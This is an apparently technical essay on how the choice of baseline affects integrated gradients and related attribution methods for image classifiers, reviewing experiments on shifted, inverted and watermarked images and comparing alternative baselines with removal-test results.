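A program that computes IG already has both factors, so printing them takes almost no extra computation. A reader could then tell the vaccination's $0 \times (-4)$ from the $0 \times 0$ of an unused feature at its baseline value. Printing both factors also helps for XNOR at (0, 0), where both slopes are −1. It doesn't help at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, because the average slope is zero.

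Slopes cannot replace contributions. In the house-price test by Hama and colleagues, ordering the features by the plain gradient gave an area of −0.093, worse than a random order. They suggest this may be because the gradient does not use the particular reference house. Slopes also depend on the units, as the −4 and −2 in the table show.

For a yes-or-no feature, sensitivity can be measured independently of the units by switching the answer to its opposite and recording the change in output. This is occlusion with the opposite answer as the baseline. For the patient, removing the fever changes the score by −1 and adding the vaccination changes it by −4. These numbers are the same in {0,1}, in {-1,1} and with a renamed column, because every encoding describes the same two patients. In the AND-NOT alarm at (1, 0), flipping either feature changes the output by −1. Flipping either feature also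 changes the output by −1 in XNOR at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two inputs for which IG in {0,1} returned only zeros.

Flipping has limits too, because the changes don't add up to the output. For the AND-NOT alarm they total −2, while the output is 1. Flipping one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If the rule is "x₁ or x₂" and both features are present, flipping either one leaves the output at 1, so both seem irrelevant. IG in {0,1} with a zero baseline gives each of them 1/2.

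## Images whose pixel values are shifted or inverted

A photograph looks the same whether its file stores black as 0, −1 or 1, as long as the display software follows the same convention. Two experiments changed how images were encoded without changing what they showed. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain and TU Berlin shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits and corrected the network so that its outputs stayed the same. In 2026, another team inverted the brightness values of cat and dog photographs and trained new networks on them. Several attribution methods gave different explanations after the recoding.

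### A shift that the first layer absorbs

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on the MNIST digits, with the black background encoded as 0 and the white strokes as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the background −1 and the strokes 0.

They didn't train a second network for the shifted digits. They copied the first one and changed only the biases in its first layer. If a first-layer neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, and $m$ is the shift, the new bias is $b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m$. The neuron then receives

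$$w\cdot(x+m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + w\cdot m + b_1 - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b_1,$$

which is what it received before. All later layers see the same numbers too, so both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. The slopes are also identical, since adding a constant to a pixel doesn't change how fast the output responds to it.

Gradient × input multiplies those identical slopes by different pixel values. If $g$ is a pixel's slope, its score changes from $x\,g$ to $(x-1)\,g$:

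| Pixel | Score in [0,1] | Score in [−1,0] |
|---|---|---|
| White stroke | $g$ | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | $-g$ |

In the original encoding, only the strokes can appear in the explanation. After the shift, pure white strokes score zero, so the explanation consists of the background.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet each gave identical maps for the two networks. Guided backpropagation passes the output signal back through the network and discards negative signals, while PatternNet passes it back along patterns estimated from the training data. None of the three methods multiplies the result by the pixel values. IG also gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data set, because that value shifted from 0 to −1 along with the digits. With a vector of zeros as the baseline, the IG map changed, because zero represented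 black before the shift and white after it. The LRP map changed as well. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave identical maps only when the method it was averaging did.

PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, passed. Like LRP, it distributes a neuron's score among its inputs, but it gives input $i$ the share $w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ depends on how the input and the neuron's output vary together in the data. Adding a constant to a pixel doesn't change its covariances, so the shares stay the same. The drawback is that the rule doesn't use the pixel's value in the image being explained, so a pixel gets the same share of a neuron's score in every image that activates the neuron, whether the pixel is black or white.

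### A checkerboard and a cat

With the darkest-pixel baseline, IG's map stayed the same because every pixel was shifted by the same amount. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every digit and corrected the biases as before. IG's map now changed whichever baseline was used, and the checkerboard was visible in it.

If the light squares add $c$ to a pixel and the dark squares add nothing, the smallest pixel value is still 0, so the darkest-pixel baseline is still a uniform image of zeros. A background pixel in a light square used to equal the baseline and now differs from it by $c$. In the original coding, this baseline is $0 - m$, a checkerboard with negative squares. IG therefore compares the digit with a checkerboard, which is why a checkerboard appears in the attributions.

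For their last experiment, they started from the explanation they wanted, a hand-drawn cat, and calculated the shift that would produce it. If $\hat s$ is the picture of the cat, $x$ a chosen digit and $g$ its slopes, then pixel by pixel

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{g} - x \qquad\text{gives}\qquad (x+m)\,g = \hat s.$$

Gradient × input would return only the cat. The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The cat was still recognisable in the maps from gradient × input, LRP, and IG with both baselines, but PatternAttribution was unaffected.

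Someone who wanted to make a cat appear in the explanation of a digit would need to control both the preprocessing and the network's biases. But people also shift each pixel by its own constant for innocent reasons, such as when they subtract the average image of the training set. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice the cat but could easily miss a similar distortion in an audio or language model.

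### Input invariance and the baseline left behind

The paper uses these results to argue for input invariance, the requirement that an explanation respond to a transformation of the input in the same way the model does. This goal is hard to object to, because a radiologist would not want the highlighted part of a scan to depend on whether a programmer stored black as 0 or −1.

Whether IG violates input invariance depends on whether the rule for choosing the baseline counts as part of the method. The recoding proof in the previous section shows that IG's map stays the same if the user moves the baseline with the image. In the checkerboard experiment, that means adding the checkerboard to the baseline, and in the cat experiment, it means adding the faint cat. Kindermans and colleagues instead kept the rule fixed, using zero or the smallest value in the data regardless of what those numbers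 represented after the shift.

Kindermans and colleagues republished the paper as a book chapter in 2019. They had thanked Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of IG, for their feedback, but neither seems to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to a reply is Sundararajan and Najmi's affine scale invariance, in which the baseline moves with the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), which Sundararajan co-wrote, had proved this property before the dispute for a family of cost-sharing methods that includes the one behind IG. As stated, that proof assumes a positive stretch and a positive shift, so it doesn't cover a shift of −1 or an inversion, but the algebra in the previous section works for both.

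A baseline can also follow a recoding without anybody moving it by hand. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) predicts house prices in New Taipei City from six features and uses the average house as the baseline. Raw and normalised inputs look quite different as lists of numbers, yet IG gives identical attributions for them. If every value of a feature becomes $c\,x + d$, so does its average. The same reasoning shows which of the obvious rules for images would have survived which recoding:

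| Rule for the baseline | Same shift for all pixels | Checkerboard shift | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | no | no | no |
| Smallest value in the data set | yes | no | no |
| Average image, pixel by pixel | yes | yes | yes |

The approach in the last row would also have kept the planted cat out of the attribution, although Kindermans and colleagues did not test it. They concede that many of the methods would have passed if normalising the data had first undone the shift. They don't consider this a general solution, because other transformations would need other corrections.

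So the experiment counts against gradient × input and basic LRP as methods, because they have no baseline to adjust. For IG, it shows only that a fixed number is an unsafe default. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, the Captum software library uses a baseline of zero when the user doesn't supply one. A user who changes the preprocessing and forgets this default gets a different explanation without a warning.

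Input invariance is a weaker requirement than it looks. A method that gave every pixel the same score would satisfy it. The plain gradient passed partly because the experiments only included shifts; a change of scale would have changed the gradient. Moving the baseline correctly preserves the user's original comparison, whether or not it was a good one. An all-black image and an all-white image are both possible baselines for a handwritten digit, and input invariance doesn't determine which to use.

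### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked whether attribution methods highlight what a network has learned or merely what stands out in a picture. A much-cited earlier study had used LRP to find that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

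The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent light watermark, a Q-shaped logo with some text, so a network could use it as a clue that the animal was a dog. In a balanced version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third version, none did. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, were trained on each version, and every network was then tested on the same photographs with and without the watermark.

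The networks learned to use the watermark when it was more common in one class. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random photograph of one class above a random photograph of the other. Networks trained on the uneven version scored 0.92 on similar data but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of data.

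They measured the watermark's relative importance by taking the absolute values of all attributions and dividing the average for the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means that the explanation emphasised the watermark no more than the image as a whole. They then inverted the brightness values, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 brightest, and repeated the experiment with newly trained networks. The table gives the relative importance for watermarked photographs of cats under the normal encoding, and the direction of the watermark's effect after the inversion.

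| | Uneven | Balanced | No watermark in training | After inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | reversed, except no visible effect for networks trained without watermarks |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | reversed |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | reversed |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | persisted |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | persisted |
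| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | reversed |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | persisted |

The last two rows don't use a network. One uses the photograph's raw pixel values as the explanation, and the other uses an edge detector, which responds to sharp changes in brightness.

Under the normal coding, most methods gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance, even in networks whose training data had no watermarks. The same pixels had close to average importance when the watermark was absent. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while the choice between uneven and balanced training data explained at most 3%.

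Clark and colleagues report the results for inverted images less precisely, giving only histograms and verbal descriptions of the shifts. Their descriptions also disagree slightly. In the results section, they report that the effect persists for LRP-αβ in all three kinds of network, but in the discussion they mention it for the networks trained on uneven and watermark-free data and omit those trained on balanced data.

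### Salience or multiplication

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, by which they mean features such as high intensity or strong local contrast. But visual salience can't explain the reversal, because inverting the photographs changes only the pixel values. The watermark keeps the same edges and would be just as conspicuous to a viewer.

A simpler explanation, based on the methods section, is that the three methods whose effect reversed (IG, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε) all multiply by the pixel value because their baseline is zero. Clark and colleagues ran IG with Captum's default settings, which according to Captum use a zero baseline, and gave Gradient SHAP an explicit baseline of zeros. Gradient SHAP averages slopes at random points between the baseline and the input, so with a single baseline of zeros it approximates IG, which explains why the two have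 almost the same numbers in the table. LRP-ε, which is basic LRP with a small number added to the denominator to keep it stable, has a zero baseline built in.

We can estimate the size of this effect from how the watermark was made. A pixel of brightness $x$ under the logo becomes $1 - t\,(1-x)$, with $t$ between 0.2 and 0.4. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 therefore rises to between 0.8 and 0.9 in the normal coding and drops to between 0.1 and 0.2 in the inverted one. If its slope stayed the same size, its score would grow by 60 to 80% under the normal coding and shrink by 60 to 80% under the inverted one.

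Inverting a pixel changes its value from $x$ to $1-x$ and, in an exactly recoded network, its gradient from $g$ to $-g$. Gradient × input then gives $(1-x)(-g) = (x-1)\,g$, the same score as for the digits that Kindermans and colleagues shifted by −1. Zero represents white in both encodings, so gradient × input and zero-baseline IG both measure attributions relative to white.

Deconvolution fits this account. It sends the output signal back through the weights, discards negative signals at each ReLU, and doesn't multiply by the pixel value at the end. In an exactly inverted network, its map would only change sign, and Clark and colleagues drop the signs. Its effect should therefore persist, as it did, whether or not deconvolution is especially sensitive to edges.

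The result for LRP-αβ is harder to explain. The method distributes positive and negative contributions separately, but in its standard form each contribution is still a pixel value times a weight. The watermark should therefore have lost importance under the inverted coding, but it didn't. Clark and colleagues give the settings α = 2 and β = −1 but don't say whether the first layer follows a different rule, which would matter a great deal here.

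Multiplication by the pixel values also cannot account for all of the emphasis under the normal coding. If every pixel had an equally steep slope, IG's relative importance would equal that of the raw pixel values, 1.40. The actual values range from 1.72 to 2.44 for cats, so the slopes must on the whole be steeper under the watermark. They seem to be steepest in networks trained without watermarks. This would help explain why IG's effect vanished in those networks after the inversion instead of reversing, since very steep slopes can compensate for small pixel values.

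Clark and colleagues come close to the simpler explanation when they infer from the inverted photographs that raw intensity matters more than local contrast, and when they describe Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε as highly sensitive to raw feature values. In these cases, what they call salience is largely distance from zero. The distinction affects what a user should do next, because a user can change the baseline of IG but cannot remove salience from a photograph.

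Even with a different baseline, these maps would hardly distinguish a network that relies on the watermark from one that doesn't. If a user had set IG's baseline to 1 for the inverted photographs, so that it still represented black, the watermark should again have scored about twice the average in all three kinds of network.

A watermark can affect a network's output without being a useful clue, so that finding calls for a more cautious interpretation than Clark and colleagues give when they call the attributions largely independent of the model. Their networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 on the uneven test data. The watermark evidently affected their output, so highlighting it in an explanation was not a mistake.

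The other reason is that Clark and colleagues deliberately dropped the signs of the scores, to measure importance regardless of class. In a network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, the watermark's pixels should tend to push the score towards "dog", whereas in a balanced network they may push in both directions and cancel out. Without the signs, the two cases look alike. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had raised this objection earlier, when Adebayo and colleagues claimed that networks with random weights produce much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the resemblance to an analysis that ignored the signs and counted pixels that score zero only because of the baseline. Adding up the signed scores under the watermark would be an easy further test.

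### Recoded networks and retrained networks

Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks that compute the same function on differently encoded inputs, so any change in the attribution maps had to come from the explanation method. Clark and colleagues trained new networks after the inversion, so changes in their maps could also come from the new networks working differently. For the networks trained on uneven data, the AUROC was 0.923 before the inversion and 0.922 after it, but this doesn't rule out such a difference, because two networks can make equally many mistakes for different reasons.

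How pixels are encoded can affect what a network learns. During training, the correction to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black. In [0,1] they are 0, so the data never change their weights, which stay at their random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. In [−1,0] they are −1, and their weights do change. If Kindermans and colleagues had trained a second network on the shifted images, it might well have responded differently to a stray mark in a corner, and even the plain gradient would have given a different map.

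They state that the gradient-based methods would fail their test for networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical for every input. This is true of guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which depend on the weights inside the network. It can't be true of the plain gradient if the predictions match for literally every input, because two functions that agree everywhere also have the same slopes. Retrained networks usually agree only on most of the tested images.

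For the cats and dogs, retraining probably matters less than one might fear. Clark and colleagues used batch normalisation after each convolution, a step that subtracts the average of the convolution's outputs over a group of images and divides by their standard deviation. A filter with weights $-w$, applied to an inverted image, computes

$$-w\cdot(1-x) = w\cdot x - \textstyle\sum_i w_i,$$

and the normalisation removes the constant at the end. Flipping the signs of the first-layer weights therefore undoes the inversion. The usual random starting weights are as likely to be $w$ as $-w$, so training on inverted photographs should produce the same variety of networks as training on normal ones. This assumes that the normalisation comes before the ReLU. It also ignores the edges of the photographs, where many networks add a border of zeros that would be black in one coding and white in the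 other.

The remaining difference is the ordinary one between two networks that start from different random weights, and it is visible in explanations. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) traces artefacts in saliency maps to the starting weights and removes them by averaging over many initialisations. Comparing the maps of a single photograph before and after the inversion would therefore be risky. But Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks for each version of the data (five starting points for each of five ways of splitting the photographs), and it is hard to see how chance differences could reverse the effect for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in every setting. A cleaner test would have kept the trained networks, flipped their first-layer weights and corrected the biases, as Kindermans and colleagues did.

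### Brighter and darker photographs

Clark and colleagues also changed the brightness of whole photographs without changing the coding. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They then adjusted the lightness to follow one of three distributions, with averages of 1/3 for dark pictures, 1/2 for normal ones and 2/3 for bright ones. In one version of the training data, half of the animals were dark and half of the vehicles were bright, so lightness was a clue to the class. In another, dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes, and in the third, all pictures had normal lightness.

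The importance each method gave to lightness, relative to the average of the three channels, was higher for bright pictures than for normal ones and lower for dark pictures. This held for every method except Deconvolution, whatever the network had learned. Multiplication by the input predicts this pattern. If all slopes were equal, and hue and saturation averaged 0.4 each, the relative importance of lightness would be 0.88 for dark pictures, 1.15 for normal ones and 1.36 for bright ones. LRP-αβ, the difficult case among the watermarks, also followed the pixel values here.

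Deconvolution showed no noticeable difference between dark, normal and bright pictures when lightness was not a useful clue. When lightness was a clue, it gave slightly more importance to the lightness of dark and bright pictures than to that of normal ones. Clark and colleagues regard this as the desired behaviour. Deconvolution is the only method in the comparison that doesn't multiply by the input. However, the watermark results are a reason not to recommend it on this basis, since in that test it distinguished the uneven from the balanced training data no better than the other methods did.

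A zero baseline also causes a problem for the hue channel. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, which by convention starts at red. A pure red pixel has a hue of 0, so IG with a zero baseline gives it a hue score of 0. A red that leans slightly towards purple has a hue close to 1, almost as far from the baseline as possible, although most people could not tell the two reds apart. Clark and colleagues measured lightness against an average that includes the hue scores, so starting the circle at green would have changed their numbers for lightness too.

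## Dark objects in photographs and replacements for the black baseline

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied IG to a photograph of a killer whale, which is mostly black. The resulting map doesn't highlight the animal's black parts, because the baseline is a black image and a pixel that equals its baseline value scores zero. The omission isn't due to a poor network, since Inception V4 recognised the whale with high confidence and correctly sorts more than 80% of photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection.

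Few pixels in a photograph are exactly black, but dark ones lose nearly as much attribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness 0.9 is 18 times as far from the black baseline as a pixel of brightness 0.05, so the darker pixel would need an average slope 18 times as steep to get the same score.

IG gives credit to whatever changes along the path, as with fever in the AND-NOT alarm. The whale's flank stays black while the water around it brightens, so IG credits the water with a rise in the "killer whale" score that depends on the contrast between the two. Sturmfels and colleagues also wonder why a map of a goldfinch highlights the green background. The same process might be part of the reason, though they don't test this.

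In a medical image, the dark region that a black baseline treats as missing can be the evidence for the diagnosis. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained networks on 2,400 photographs to tell melanoma from two kinds of benign skin lesion. They used random noise as the baseline instead of black because black is strongly associated with melanoma. With a black baseline, if a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.1, a pixel of the healthy skin beside it has 0.7 and both have the same average slope, the skin pixel scores seven times as much as the lesion pixel. They show no map with a black baseline for comparison, so their baseline was a design choice and not an experimental result, but the lower score for dark pixels follows directly from the formula.

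### One hidden colour for every single-colour baseline

Changing the colour of the baseline only changes which objects disappear. In the online article by Sturmfels and colleagues, readers can choose a colour from a photograph as the baseline, and pixels of that colour disappear from the attribution map even when they belong to the main object. More generally, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) state in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* that a constant baseline tends to give too much importance to features far from its value and too little to those close to it. They regard this as a bias because a pixel's brightness doesn't indicate its importance.

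A black baseline also affects bright colours, because IG treats a pixel's red, green and blue channels as separate features. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue, so only the missing blue distinguishes it from white. With a black baseline, IG gives the blue channel an attribution of exactly 0.

Many networks take pixel values from −1 to 1. A baseline of zeros is then a mid-grey image, and the attribution map hides grey objects, such as elephants and roads. Other networks, including those of Margeloiu and colleagues, standardise each channel using ImageNet statistics, so zero is the dataset's average colour and black is a negative number. As with the inverted brightness values in the previous section, the colour that a zero baseline hides depends on the encoding, so readers of a map have to check what zero means after preprocessing.

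### The most distant image and the blurred copy

Sturmfels and colleagues compare four replacements for a single-colour baseline. The first is the valid image farthest from the photograph, measured by the sum of absolute differences between pixel values. If values range from 0 to 1, every pixel darker than 0.5 gets a baseline of 1 and every brighter one gets 0. Each pixel then differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, and the black flank of the whale differs by 1.

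But this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent missing information. If the network can still recognise a whale from its outline in the negative, the outline contributes to both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ and cancels out in the difference. The baseline also switches abruptly at 0.5. Two almost identical greys of 0.49 and 0.51 have baselines of 1 and 0, so their distances are −0.51 and +0.51, and they get opposite scores if their average slopes are the same.

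The second replacement is a blurred copy of the photograph, in which each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it. Sturmfels and colleagues take this idea from Fong and Vedaldi's work on deleting parts of images. A blurred photograph matches most people's notion of missing detail. It also makes small dark objects visible in the attribution map, because their brighter surroundings lighten the baseline at those pixels.

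With a blurred baseline, large dark objects stay hidden except near their edges. Suppose a black area meets a white one along a straight line, and the blur has a width of σ = 20 pixels, as in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues. The baseline for a black pixel is about 0.5 at the border, 0.16 at 20 pixels inside the black area, and 0.02 at 40 pixels. The middle of a large black object is therefore almost as hidden as with a black baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards fine detail, since pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less importance.

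### Random noise

A third option is to draw each baseline pixel uniformly at random from the valid range, so that no colour is singled out in advance. However, a single noise image still matches the photograph in places. About one mid-tone channel value in ten will lie within 0.05 of its baseline and score close to zero, which produces speckles in the map that have nothing to do with the network.

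The fourth option is Gaussian noise centred on the photograph itself, so that each baseline pixel is $x'_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard deviation of σ. This time the distance from the baseline is random for every pixel, whatever its colour:

$$x_i - x'_i = -\varepsilon_i.$$

Sturmfels and colleagues omit the minus sign in their version, which would reverse the sign of every score. Their maps are unaffected because they show absolute values.

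The obvious remedy for speckles is to average over many noise images, but with Gaussian noise, averaging removes more than the speckles. If a pixel's slope is constant, its scores are $-\varepsilon_i$ times that slope, and they average to zero. This happens to every pixel. It is consistent with completeness, because in a linear model the noisy copies have on average the same output as the original. In a smoothly curved model with a small σ, the part that survives is approximately

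$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2},$$

which depends on how the slope changes and not on how steep it is. Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noise within the valid pixel range, and this prevents the cancellation for very dark and very bright pixels. A black pixel's baseline can only be brighter than the pixel itself.

Sturmfels and colleagues also connect Gaussian baselines with SmoothGrad. The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input computes slopes at noisy copies of the image and multiplies them by the noisy pixel values. IG averaged over Gaussian baselines multiplies by the noise alone, and also samples points between the noisy copy and the image. Both methods treat neighbouring pixels as independent. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph mostly have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. This no longer works when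 the noise is independent, which they suggest may be why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth.

### Averaging over training images

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses real photographs as baselines. To derive it, start with IG for one baseline $x'$ and average over a distribution $D$ of baselines. The integral over $\alpha$ is itself an average over numbers between 0 and 1, so both averages can be written as one expectation:

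$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

A program samples a training image, picks a random point on the line between it and the photograph, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. It repeats this $k$ times and averages the results. Completeness holds for each baseline separately, so the exact scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. With a limited number of samples, the sum is less accurate than IG's, and Sturmfels and colleagues leave users to decide whether avoiding colour blindness is worth the loss of accuracy.

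Take a single black pixel with value 0 and suppose its slope is 2 everywhere. Three baseline images have the values 0, 0.5 and 1 at that position. The pixel's scores are

$$(0-0)\cdot 2 = 0,\qquad (0-0.5)\cdot 2 = -1,\qquad (0-1)\cdot 2 = -2,$$

and their average is −1. With a black baseline alone, the score would have been 0. The negative sign is correct, because a brighter pixel would have raised the output. On the flank of a killer whale, one would expect brighter pixels to lower the "killer whale" score, and with a slope of −2 the same calculation gives +1.

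If the pixel has a value of 0.5 and a slope of 2, the three scores are +1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. In a linear model, expected gradients give the same result as IG with the average baseline, so the hidden colour has moved from black to grey. Averaging over many images of uniform noise also hides grey. With training images as baselines, the hidden value is the training-set average at that position and channel.

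Averaging over baselines improves on using the average image because real networks are not linear. Suppose the output is highest when the pixel is mid-grey, with a slope of 2 below 0.5 and −2 above it. A grey pixel then scores +1 against the black baseline, 0 against the grey one and $(0.5-1)\cdot(-2) = +1$ against the white one. The average is 2/3, whereas IG with a grey baseline gives 0. Expected gradients can therefore detect a dependence on average colours, but only if the slope differs between darker and brighter baselines.

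Bright or dark backgrounds also stand out from an average of unrelated photographs. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) report that expected gradients often assign too much importance to irrelevant background, while IG assigns too little to dark pixels. They support both claims with example images but no measurements. The claim about IG follows from its formula, but the one about expected gradients is harder to judge, because people decide by eye that a background is irrelevant, and a network may well use the sea to recognise a whale.

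### Leaving out the distance

All of these baselines are meant to keep the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ away from zero. Another option is to drop the factor and report only the average slope along the path. Even with a black baseline, a pixel with an average slope of −2 then gets −2 whether it is black or white, so brightness no longer affects the ranking directly. It can still affect the ranking indirectly, because the slopes come from a path that starts at the baseline.

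Deng and colleagues reach nearly the same result while keeping the factor. To treat all pixels equally, they consider a baseline that adds the same constant to every pixel of the photograph, $x' = x + c$. Each pixel's score is then $-c$ times its average slope, which ranks the pixels by slope alone. They add that such a baseline usually changes the network's output very little. The scores therefore sum to nearly zero and explain little about how the network recognized a whale. Pixels close to white would also exceed the valid range if $c$ is positive.

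Without the factor, the attributions lose completeness. In a linear model with an output of $2x_1 + 3x_2$, a black baseline and an input of (0, 1), IG gives 0 and 3, which add up to the output. The average slopes are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, although the output rose by only 3. As in the vaccination example, the slopes measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

### Comparisons chosen with the help of the network

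Yang and colleagues look for baselines near the input, partly because they trust slopes at the input more than slopes far away. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), IG with a zero baseline attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$, although $x_1$ has three times the slope of $x_2$ there. They call this misleading, but the attributions correctly describe how the output rose from 0 to 6, since most of the path runs through the region where $x_2$ has the larger slope. They are objecting to contribution as a measure, and want something closer to sensitivity.

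Their method, Local Path Integration, sorts the training images into groups by the network's outputs. It then picks representative images from the photograph's group and uses them as baselines in the same way as expected gradients. In theory, the baselines should lie in a region where the network behaves like a single linear function, but the groups are much too broad for that. Yang and colleagues use nine for one network and seven for another, so each group covers well over a hundred ImageNet classes on average.

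A group might still contain mainly sea animals, and then a killer whale would be compared with other photographs of the sea. That could explain why the method's maps put less emphasis on the background. Water would also be close to the baseline and receive little attribution, whether or not the network uses it. If a network recognised whales largely by the water, such a map would look more convincing than one from expected gradients but be less informative.

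*FRInGe* has the user specify a target prediction instead of a baseline image. By default, the target gives every class the same probability. The method then alters the photograph step by step until the network's prediction comes close to the target. It chooses each change to the pixels so that the prediction moves towards the next point on the shortest path between the original prediction and the target, under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It also limits the size of each step and favours smooth changes, which keeps the altered images from filling up with speckles.

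If the altered images are $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, with $x_0$ as the photograph and $F$ as the score of the class, a pixel's attribution is

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac12\left(\frac{\partial F(x_k)}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial F(x_{k+1})}{\partial x_i}\right)(x_{k+1,i} - x_{k,i}).$$

Each term is an average slope times a change in the pixel, so a black pixel can get a nonzero attribution if the method brightens it along the path. A pixel that never changes still gets 0, whatever its brightness, and a reader would have to look at the altered images to find such pixels.

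The last image may also fail to produce the target prediction. Completeness then holds for the image the procedure reached, apart from small numerical errors. *FRInGe* also acknowledges that the path depends on how the input is represented. For example, stretching pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles all distances, so an unchanged limit on step size allows only half as much change in brightness per step.

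### Evidence from removal tests

Since nobody knows the correct map for a photograph, researchers usually test maps by removing pixels. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the network's score for the class drops. Researchers treat a faster drop as a sign of a better map. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-scoring ones first.

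Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. In one test, they replaced the top-scoring pixels with either average values or a blurred version. Baselines from the training images and uniform noise outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring. In another test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each map, and all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than a random map. The object is usually near the middle of a photograph, so a box placed using a random map has a good chance of covering it. They didn't name a best baseline, partly because every method got 500 samples, although a single-colour baseline needs fewer than a distribution does.

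*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* compares a zero baseline with uniform noise on another 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The test replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches of 15 × 15 pixels with random values and measures the area under the curve of the network's scores, where a smaller area is better.

| Baseline for IG | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
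|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| Average over 20 noise images | 21.43 | 21.02 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first noise image. Averaging over more of them mainly made the maps smoother.

SmoothTaylor, the method proposed in the same paper, multiplies Gaussian noise by the slope at the noisy image. On DenseNet121 it scored 21.25 with a noise level of 0.5 but between 23.45 and 23.90 with levels from 0.0001 to 0.01, about as poorly as the zero baseline. According to the paper, very small noise stays within a region where the network is linear, so averaging can't smooth out the erratic slopes of a deep network. The cancellation described above adds to the problem, because noise multiplied by a constant slope averages to zero, leaving only chance differences between the samples.

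Yang and colleagues tested their method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and filled removed pixels with average values.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
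| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores for deletion. The plain gradient wins by a wide margin in the last column, where IG does worse than a random order, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to write that their method consistently outperforms all the others. Its lead over expected gradients in deletion is also small, and expected gradients improved when given more than the 20 baseline images per photograph that both methods used. However, Local Path Integration did better with five images than expected gradients did with 20 on the combined measure that Yang and colleagues propose, the difference between insertion and deletion.

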